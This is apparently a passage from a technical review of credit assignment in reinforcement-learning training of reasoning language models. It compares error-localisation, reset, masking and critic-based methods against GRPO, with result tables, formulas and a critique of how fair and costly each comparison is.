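| The prefix and the original step | 0.071% | 29 |
| The prefix and a replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| The prefix and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
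| The prefix and a replacement written by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |

The paper reports 32 continuations per problem, but with that many, solving 29 of 334 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The low rates in the table fit 128 continuations much better. The comparison still holds if every row used the same number of continuations.

Replacing the step raised the success rate 22-fold, but almost none of this gain came from removing the error. The policy did about as badly when it chose its own next step as when it continued from the original one, so the second bracket in the formula is practically zero. Even a perfect critic's value estimate would barely have dropped at the error. The useful information was in the replacement, and most of it came from the reference solution.

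A replacement can reveal a lot, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of length 2,025 in a certain kind of sequence, and the answer is 2,026. The replacement states that a known sequence has exactly $k+1$ distinct blocks of length $k$. It passed the check for leaked answers because it does not contain the number 2,026.

Locating the error helps more when the policy has a reasonable alternative to the wrong step. In an earlier version of InT, Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 235 easier problems. The model's success rate was 0.97% when it started from the problem alone, 2.37% when it restarted just before the error, and 3.72% when it continued from a replacement step. Locating the error accounted for about half of the total gain.

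### Which parts to imitate

Fine-tuning could use the prefix, the replacement, the successful continuation or some combination. The researchers compared these choices on 235 problems:

| Training text | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement, filtered | 7.71% | 202 |
| The same without the filter | 5.06% | 196 |
| Replacement without the prefix | 2.87% | 162 |
| Prefix, replacement and continuation | 2.31% | 111 |

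Training on the prefix matters because a correction is useful only if the model reaches the step it corrects. A model fine-tuned without the prefix may take other steps and make a different mistake. The researchers expected that imitating the continuation would narrow what the model explores in later reinforcement learning. This test showed that including the continuation hurts performance, but it doesn't establish that reduced exploration is the cause because it measured only the fine-tuned model.

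The filter requires a lot of sampling for a modest benefit. It samples 32 continuations for each of 4,048 problems, about 130,000 in total, although InT describes the method as avoiding branched rollouts. The filter kept replacements for 1,076 problems. It also rejects many helpful replacements, since one with a true success rate of 1.56% has only a 40% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

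### Why text close to the model's own trains better

Fine-tuning on a token of probability $p$ pushes its logit up with a gradient of size $1-p$, so the gradient is about 20 times larger for a token of probability 0.01 than for one of probability 0.95. InT's replacements are usually shorter than 200 tokens, compared with an average of nearly 7,000 for a whole rollout, so most of the training text is the model's own, which it already finds likely. A reference solution is unfamiliar in its wording and layout as well as its mathematics, so training on it also changes the model's writing style, when the model only needed to learn the one idea it was missing.

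InT's training text was the most likely under the original model, followed by failed solutions that the model had rewritten in full, solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the reference solutions. Performance after fine-tuning closely followed this order. Fine-tuning on unlikely text also made the model's next-token choices more random, which is a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that these results are only correlational. The reference solutions were also high-level summaries, so imitating them may have taught the model to skip the searching and checking it needs.

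*MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of the trade-off. Suppose the policy always gives the best next token a probability of at least $\nu$. Correcting $N$ tokens can then uncover successful solutions up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times less likely than those the policy would find in the same number of attempts. With $\nu = 0.01$, this factor is 100 for one correction and a million for three. At some point the solutions become too unlikely for the policy to learn from. The account assumes perfect corrections and doesn't specify where that point is, but moderate amounts of correction worked best in the experiments.

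MInTRL corrects solutions while the policy is writing them. On mathematics problems, a judge model reviews the text every 512 tokens, up to four times per solution. If it finds an error, it truncates the text there and writes a correction of at most 64 tokens before the policy resumes. Training uses a squared loss like OAPL's, so it needs no importance ratios for the judge's text. The baseline is computed from uncorrected rollouts. On two small models, MInTRL beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.4 points.

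### What InT adds to outcome-only training

The table gives InT's final results in percent. On AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. The last column is the average score across the four tests.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
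| GRPO | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| GRPO with hints | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is relative to the untrained model. GRPO alone gained 11.8 points, so InT added 2.2. The paper's overall averages, 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO, also include the reward on the training problems. On the four tests alone, InT leads by 3.0 points. Its lead was much larger on the training problems, where its reward was 28.8% and GRPO's was 13.5%. Some of that difference may come from the model memorizing the replacement steps, which the researchers checked for only by comparing solutions to two unseen problems.

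The IMO-AnswerBench result uses only 40 problems, ten from each of four fields, which the researchers selected by hand because their answers were easy to check. InT beat the larger gpt-oss-20b, which scored 23.4%, by 2.2 points, a difference of less than one problem. The comparison is also uneven because InT's training pool included the other 360 problems from the benchmark.

InT also depends on reference solutions. Most came with the datasets, and Gemini wrote the rest. The experiments include no critic and no process reward model, because no good process reward model existed for this policy and training one can take millions of rollouts. The results support using reference solutions through InT over imitating them, but they don't show whether InT assigns credit better than a learned value estimate.

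InT did less well in a test by another group. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to grade exam answers and measured its agreement with the correct marks on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.727 before training, 0.681 after InT's fine-tuning and 0.731 after reinforcement learning was added. Their own method of locating and correcting steps reached 0.794. InT's overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance, though the test had only 37 questions and grading differs from mathematics.

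### Returning to an earlier step

Sometimes the policy can already generate a better step than the one it sampled. A reset returns to an earlier prefix of the solution and samples a new continuation from the policy, without needing a reference solution. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, May 2026) uses resets in two training methods. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) resets to a random step of a failed solution. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the policy to identify the step that contains the original error, then resets to just before it.

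For each problem, the policy generates four ordinary solutions and four continuations from the reset point. Training computes GRPO advantages within each group of four and excludes the shared prefix from the update. The continuations' mean reward estimates the value at the reset point, so earlier steps receive neither credit nor blame. In the counting problem, the value just before the false claim is 0.6. If the reset is there, successful continuations get an advantage of +0.4 on average and failed ones get −0.6, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The correct first step is part of the prefix and gets no advantage.

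Samanta and colleagues justify choosing the step carefully with conservative policy iteration, a method from 2002 whose ideas underlie PPO. It mixes the current policy $\pi$ with a small share $\alpha$ of a policy $\pi^+$ that always takes the best available step:

$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi^+.$$

For a solution of $H$ steps with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ per step, the expected reward rises by at least

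$$\alpha H \bar A - \tfrac12\alpha^2H^3R_{\max}.$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average advantage of $\pi^+$ at the prefixes the current policy reaches. The first term is the gain from better steps. The second term accounts for the changed policy reaching different prefixes, where the old advantages may be wrong.

Suppose only a share $p$ of prefixes offer a step with an advantage of at least $\tau$, and the others offer almost none. Random resets sample both kinds, so the average advantage is about $p\tau$. The best $\alpha$ is proportional to $p\tau$, which makes the guaranteed gain proportional to $p^2\tau^2$. The number of samples needed to measure the average advantage is proportional to $1/(p^2\tau^2)$.

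With an oracle that recognises the improvable prefixes, training can sample and update only at those prefixes. The signal is then $\tau$ instead of $p\tau$. The policy also changes at fewer prefixes, so a larger $\alpha$ is safe. The guaranteed gain becomes proportional to $p\tau^2$ and the number of samples to $1/\tau^2$. If a tenth of prefixes are improvable, the oracle reduces the samples needed by a factor of 100 and, with the theorem's constants, makes each update's guaranteed gain five times larger.

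The theorem covers a single update with a perfect oracle and a finite set of possible steps. SRPO actually relies on the policy's own guess, and it learns only if the policy samples a better step. RRPO is also less random than the version in the theorem because it uses only failed solutions, so the gap between the methods should be smaller in practice.

SRPO scored best on seven of ten reasoning tests with the 14-billion-parameter model and on six of ten with the 7-billion-parameter one. RRPO was roughly equal to GRPO, which suggests that the choice of step matters more than resetting itself. Oddly, the larger model did not improve on the test from the same source as its olympiad training problems. It scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% with GRPO and 25.5% with SRPO. Its largest gain was in physics, where it scored 26.9% with GRPO and 45.5% with SRPO, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points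 between SRPO's runs.

On programming problems, SRPO reached a given score two to three times faster than GRPO. If that speed was measured in updates, SRPO saved about a quarter to a half of the time, because each of its updates took 1.5 times as long. The researchers trained and tested on the same 383 problems, with different unit tests, so this result provides little evidence about performance on new problems.

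SRPO also wastes many of its continuations. At the start of one programming run, 3.9% of them succeeded, and in 88% of reset groups all four continuations had the same outcome, so the group gave no training signal. By the last update, the success rate had risen to 12.5% and the share of groups without signal had fallen to 66%. On problems where the policy has almost no chance of succeeding after a reset, it needs a replacement step from elsewhere, as in InT.

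### Masking parts of the reasoning

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) use an intervention that takes less compute and requires no new text. They replace a span of the reasoning, such as an equation, with padding tokens and measure how far the log-probability of the solution's final answer falls. This takes one forward pass per span, for up to ten spans. Tokens in the most important spans then get up to four times their usual weight in the update, and tokens in the least important spans get half.

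This raised accuracy on school-level word problems by 0.8 to 1.1 points for three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, but at the end of training the gain was statistically significant for only one of them. Giving the largest weights to the least important spans lowered accuracy on all three models, so the measurement contains some information. Random weights had little effect on two of the models and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the third. The method took 32–74% more time and did not help on programming problems.

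Masking measures whether the answer depends on a span, not whether the span is correct. In the failed counting solution, masking "33 and 20" would probably make the answer 53 much less likely, so the first step would receive a larger share of the blame even though it is correct. The padding may also distort the measurement, because models do not normally see it in the middle of a text. The log-probability of an answer fell by more than 200 on average, which seems far too much for a short number.

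### When the located error is wrong

Models are only moderately good at finding their own errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When the models reasoned in separate steps, 60–80% of their guesses of where the first error was fell at or before it. With ordinary continuous reasoning, only 30–45% did, and the guesses tended to be too late. The correct location is also uncertain, since three stronger models serving as judges all chose the same step in only 51% of the stepwise solutions.

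Locating the error too late does the most harm in InT, because fine-tuning then imitates the real error along with everything else before the located step. The filter removes some of these cases, but a replacement step that contains a strong hint can still lead to a correct answer despite the earlier error.

SRPO excludes the prefix from the update, so resetting after the error mainly wastes compute. Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's resets on programming problems with Claude Opus 4.5's judgment of where the error was, and about half came too late. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the reset was early enough. The model gave only a step number in 98% of its guesses about where to reset, so having it write a short analysis first might improve them.

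In MInTRL, a misplaced correction can insert foreign text into sound reasoning, so Chen and colleagues use corrections only early in training, when the policy needs them most. The outcome reward also discourages corrected solutions that still fail.

Picking a step before the error does less harm than picking one after it. InT loses some correct steps from its training text, and SRPO becomes more like ordinary GRPO. However, the share of guesses at or before the error is a poor measure of accuracy, because a model that always picked the first step would score 100%. A useful report also gives the share of guesses that identify the exact step.

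The most direct check is to sample continuations before the located step, after the original step and after the replacement. If the success rate is already low before the step, either the error came earlier or the policy would nearly always make an error at that step. Searching backwards can help distinguish these cases. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, that finds the first error by repeatedly dividing the solution and sampling continuations. For a solution with 64 steps, halving the search range each time means testing six positions, or 192 continuations at 32 per position. The search works only if the policy has a reasonable chance of success before the error.

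Wu and colleagues offer a check that needs less compute for tasks with short answers. After each step, they append the opening of the final verdict and read the model's probabilities for the possible marks. A step that moves the expected mark away from the correct one is suspect. This takes one forward pass per step, but it measures the answer the model would give immediately, not the one it would reach after more reasoning.

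On problems that the policy never solves, a check has to replace steps. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement, at the same level of detail, can lead to a correct answer. Testing whether a step is the earliest also requires replacing the steps before it. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and reruns everything after each one, so the result depends less on one badly written correction. A solution can also contain several independent errors. InT corrects only one, whereas *Minimal Edits* repeats the process until the reasoning meets its requirements.

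A replacement step that gives away much of the solution might lead to a correct answer almost anywhere it is inserted, so its success does not confirm that the error was correctly located. We can test this by inserting the same text directly after the problem statement, or before a randomly chosen earlier step, and sampling the same number of continuations. If these succeed as often as continuations from the original position, the gain comes from the hint rather than from finding the error. InT's experiments do not include this control.

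## Judging the result against outcome-only training

To show that value estimates helped, researchers compare a training run that uses them with an outcome-only run, which they often set up less carefully. Outcome-only methods such as GRPO also have settings to tune, and a poor choice can lower accuracy by more than a good critic raises it.

### What a fair comparison needs

The run with a critic and the outcome-only run should start from the same model and use the same loss, clipping rule and length limit, so that only the advantages differ. Shan and colleagues compare GRPO, VC-PPO and their own reasoning critic, GenAC, this way. Both runs should also choose problems by the same rule. A critic can be used to select problems as well as assign credit, and a run that avoids problems the model has little chance of solving may improve even if its advantages are no better.

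Comparing training with a critic to outcome-only training at equal rollouts can favor a different method than comparing them at equal wall-clock time. A critic can reduce the number of rollouts needed and still make training slower, because it lengthens every update. The number of rollouts matters most when each attempt calls a slow tool or a paid service, and time matters most when GPUs are the bottleneck. The rollout count should include any rollouts used to pretrain the critic.

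Scores vary between runs of the same method. When Shan and colleagues trained each baseline with three random seeds, GRPO's average over six mathematics tests ranged from 49.5% to 50.2%, and VC-PPO's from 50.4% to 51.2%. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points for each method, so two runs of the same method would differ by more than 1.1 points about one time in twenty. Scores on individual tests vary more, and GRPO's on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 2.3 points. Hu and colleagues also warn that short runs can be misleading, because one faulty variant of their method collapsed only near update 1,200.

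Single-try accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. For this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves every problem 30% of the time, and another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 30% on a single try, but at $k = 8$ the first scores 94% and the second still scores 30%. If $c$ of $n$ sampled attempts at a problem are correct, the usual unbiased estimate is

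$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A critic that finds useful steps in failed attempts at hard problems ought to raise pass@k, but published comparisons with GRPO rarely check this. Wang and colleagues plot pass@4 for PPO and for TPPO, their critic that sums changes in log-odds. TPPO's pass@4 stayed above PPO's throughout training, but the plot doesn't include GRPO.

### Tuning can decide the winner

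*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a small model that has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. A team that tried only the default would have concluded that critics don't work. The near-tie is unsurprising because at $\lambda = 1$ both methods weight a token by the final reward minus a baseline, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

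The same paper points out another difference, unrelated to the critic, in how PPO and GRPO apply the penalty for leaving the reference policy. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so it accumulates over a response and may discourage long ones. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss. A fair test would treat it the same way in both methods or remove it from both.

Other groups also had success with $\lambda = 1$. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, describes two. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained stably with plain PPO at this setting, and PPO performed much better than GRPO in Logic-RL, though Logic-RL trained only on one family of logic puzzles. But in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO training on four olympiad problems at $\lambda = 1$ broke down around step 100 as the returns grew exponentially,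 while training on eight MATH problems with a lower $\lambda$ was stable. The two runs used different problems, so $\lambda$ may explain only part of the difference.

GRPO is just as sensitive to its own settings. On the four mathematics tests that Hou and colleagues used for SAO, their single-rollout method, ordinary GRPO averaged 67.7% and SAO averaged 83.6%. Of that 16-point difference, 12 points come from SAO's token mask, which needs no critic. A stripped-down SAO, labelled as having only the mask, averaged 80.9%, which is 2.7 points below the full method. The improvements to critic training therefore probably account for most of the remaining four points.

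### Ordinary critics roughly tie with GRPO

The table shows average accuracy in percent from papers that compare critics with outcome-only methods that use groups of rollouts. GRPO-X is a modern version of GRPO with dynamic sampling and masks for stale tokens. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Paper | Policy and tests | Outcome-only | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | Qwen2.5 32B, AIME 2024 | DAPO about 50 | VAPO 60.4 |
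| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, six mathematics tests | GRPO 50.2 | VC-PPO 50.4, GenAC 51.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, seven mathematics tests | GRPO 35.4 | PPO 34.6, VAPO 32.0, TPPO 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, seven mathematics tests | GRPO 38.5 | PPO 37.5, VAPO 37.6, TPPO 45.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | GRPO 19.0 | PPO 16.3, TPPO 19.9 |
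| Shen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, five mathematics tests | GRPO-X 42.7 | S3AC 43.3 |
| Shen and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B, three years of AIME | GRPO-X 29.5 | S3AC 31.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | Intern-S2-Preview 35B, seven mixed tests | GRPO-X 76.4 | S3AC 80.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Intern-S2 397B, five mixed tests | GRPO-X 85.1 | S3AC 87.3 |

Training with an ordinary critic gives results close to GRPO's on the Qwen3 models and worse than GRPO's on Llama. Chen and colleagues found that their PPO critic was hardly more accurate than the group's mean reward on new problems, which is a likely reason for these results. The critic did slightly better than the group mean on problems it had already trained on, so the number of passes over the data can affect the comparison.

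VC-PPO slightly outperformed GRPO across repeated runs. Its three runs averaged 50.9% and GRPO's averaged 50.0%, and every VC-PPO run beat every GRPO run. GenAC has only one run. It scored 0.7 points above the best VC-PPO run, which is about the same as the spread among VC-PPO's own runs. Most of GenAC's lead over the VC-PPO run in the table comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it scored about four points higher. On the other four tests, the two were within 0.7 points of each other.

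VAPO's ten-point lead is harder to assess because it is measured against DAPO's published score, not a new run. VAPO also adds a loss that imitates correct solutions, so the critic may not be responsible for the whole gain. The lead disappeared in Wang and colleagues' test, but their list of VAPO's settings does not mention critic pretraining, and VAPO failed without it in its developers' own ablation. Wang and colleagues also report using 32 attempts per problem on the AIME and AMC, but VAPO's scores there are all values that four attempts per problem could produce, so they are probably noisier than GRPO's. Hou and colleagues found VAPO ahead of GRPO on the 2025 AIME, by 91.3% to 84.2%, when neither had the mask, but this is also weak evidence because both runs collapsed.

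TPPO's gains over GRPO, 6 to 7 points on the Qwen3 models, are the largest in the table after VAPO's. However, Shan and colleagues got much better results from GRPO on the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The table compares the two papers' results on the tests they share.

| Test | GRPO in the TPPO paper | TPPO | GRPO in the GenAC paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 26.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
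| AMC | 59.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 79.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Minerva | 46.0 | 49.8 | 42.1 |
| Average | 43.4 | 50.1 | 50.2 |

The papers used different training problems and sampling settings, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a well-run GRPO matched TPPO on average and beat it on five of the six tests, which suggests that much of TPPO's lead comes from a weak baseline. The baseline for the programming results may also be weak. TPPO beat PPO by 15.5 points on LiveCodeBench, but 4.3 of those points come from PPO falling below the untrained model, and there is no GRPO run for comparison.

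### Where S3AC's gain comes from

S3AC's 4.1-point gain at 35 billion parameters combines two uses of the critic, estimating advantages and selecting problems. S3AC scored 79.0% when problems were drawn uniformly, so about 2.6 points come from better advantages and the rest of the training recipe, and about 1.5 from problem selection. GRPO-X had no selection rule, although it could have used one based on past success rates, which doesn't require a critic. At 397 billion parameters, both methods drew problems uniformly, so problem selection doesn't affect the comparison. S3AC still led by 2.2 points and scored higher on all five tests.

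Longer responses may explain some of S3AC's gain. Near the end of training the 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC's responses averaged 25,200 tokens and GRPO-X's 20,300. On R1-Distill, S3AC's test responses were about a third longer. On Qwen2.5-Math, where the two methods produced equally long responses, S3AC led by only 0.6 points. Learning to reason for longer could be a real benefit of better credit assignment, since a critic can avoid penalizing the sound parts of a long response that fails. But users pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers, so a comparison should report length along with accuracy.

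Shen and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different seeds, and at 35 billion parameters they report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the test problems. A 0.6-point gain could easily be due to chance. The gains on the two large models are probably real, because they appear on every test and are several times as large as the variation between seeds that Shan and colleagues measured.

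### Training with one rollout per problem

GRPO has no baseline without a group of rollouts, so a critic should help more in that setting. On a 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC with single rollouts scored 80.9%. REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across the batch, scored 70.4%, and FlashREINFORCE, which subtracts the batch mean, scored 67.4%. Both critic-free runs improved at first and then deteriorated. REINFORCE++ ended with a success rate of about 6% on its training problems, while S3AC kept most of its gains for 1,600 updates.

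The 80.9% does not show that single rollouts are as efficient as groups. S3AC's single-rollout run used 8,192 rollouts per batch, twice as many as the group runs kept. With 4,096, it scored 76.9% with problem selection and 74.4% without, compared with 76.4% for GRPO-X. (The group runs also generated some rollouts that dynamic sampling discarded, so the true budgets were closer than these figures suggest.)

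Another problem with the FlashREINFORCE comparison is that Shen and colleagues' training logs show eight updates per batch for every method, whereas FlashREINFORCE's developers make only one. FlashREINFORCE might have lasted longer with its intended schedule.

On R1-Distill, FlashREINFORCE scored 30.4% and S3AC scored 29.8%, but Shen and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences on this model. The length limit also hurt S3AC more, cutting off 29% of its test responses compared with 12% of FlashREINFORCE's. On Qwen2.5-Math, FlashREINFORCE scored 36.0% and S3AC scored 43.0%, but there the limit hurt FlashREINFORCE more, cutting off 41% of its responses compared with 9% of S3AC's. At this scale, the choice of length limit may affect the scores as much as the choice of baseline.

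Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a critic can reduce the number of rollouts needed even when it doesn't raise accuracy. On the 8-billion-parameter base model, PPO scored 37.5% with eight rollouts per problem and 37.4% with one, while TPPO scored 45.9% with eight and 44.9% with one. The listed batch size is 64 problems, so the single-rollout runs apparently used an eighth as many rollouts per batch. If they ran for the same number of batches, ordinary PPO scored within about a point of GRPO while using an eighth as many rollouts. The paper has no critic-free run with one rollout per problem, so some of this reduction might be possible without a critic.

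### Counting the cost

Shan and colleagues estimate compute by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens of rollouts, generation takes about $2PT$ operations, recomputing the old probabilities another $2PT$, and training $6PT$, so GRPO needs $10PT$. A critic as large as the policy processes and trains on the same tokens, which adds $8PT$. GenAC's critic also generates about 300 tokens of reasoning for every 120 tokens of the solution, so it processes $3.5T$ tokens and adds $28PT$.

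| Method | Compute per iteration (PPO = 1) | Whole run, including critic pretraining (GRPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| GenAC | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| VinePPO, four continuations | 4.3 | 7.8 |

GenAC scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO in the main comparison but used 4.5 times the compute. Scoring ten segments per response instead of about 33 would reduce its compute per iteration from 3.8 to 2.4 times GRPO's, but Shan and colleagues did not test how this affects accuracy. They also did not give GRPO the extra compute. More rollouts might not have helped much, since an eightfold increase raised GRPO's AIME score by only 0.4 points in the double-rollout experiments described earlier.

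Operation counts overstate how much a conventional critic slows training. S3AC took 27–40% more time per update than GRPO-X, even though it trained its critic on every batch twice. Generating text one token at a time is slow for the number of operations involved, and a conventional critic only processes text that has already been generated. GenAC's critic also generates text, so operation counts may overstate its slowdown less.

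The comparison at 397 billion parameters uses 1,200 updates for both GRPO-X and S3AC, but GRPO-X could make about 1,520 to 1,680 updates in the time S3AC takes to make 1,200. The extra updates might close the 2.2-point gap if GRPO-X was still improving.

Pretraining the critic also takes rollouts. The mixed set for S3AC's 35-billion-parameter critic contained about 42% as many rollouts as the policy's own training, which used roughly 778,000 over 1,520 updates. A new team could start with rollouts from the initial policy alone, since that set was a fifth the size of the mixed one and lowered the final score by only about a point.

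### What released models use

Most leading open models appear to be trained without a critic. Shen and colleagues cite the 2026 technical reports on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview as examples. They explain that learning values is difficult and computationally demanding when responses are long, the only reward comes at the end, and the policy keeps changing. S3AC started from Intern-S2 models, so a critic can still improve models from a family developed without one.

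DeepSeek's developers preferred GRPO because PPO needed extra compute for tuning and extra memory for the critic. They also argued that long reasoning makes values harder to predict, because a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The value is still meaningful, since it accounts for continuations in which the model corrects itself, but a critic that only detects mistakes will often be wrong.

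GLM-5.2 is the main exception. Its developers used SAO, with a critic, to train the model to act as an agent. Sampling a group of attempts at each task causes delays, and a live environment may allow only one attempt. *T1* describes another agent, a terminal agent trained using PPO with a full-size critic and $\lambda = 1$. There is still little direct evidence that critics help in agent training. Shen and colleagues did not test multi-turn tasks, and SAO's advantage over masked GRPO on real software issues was small.
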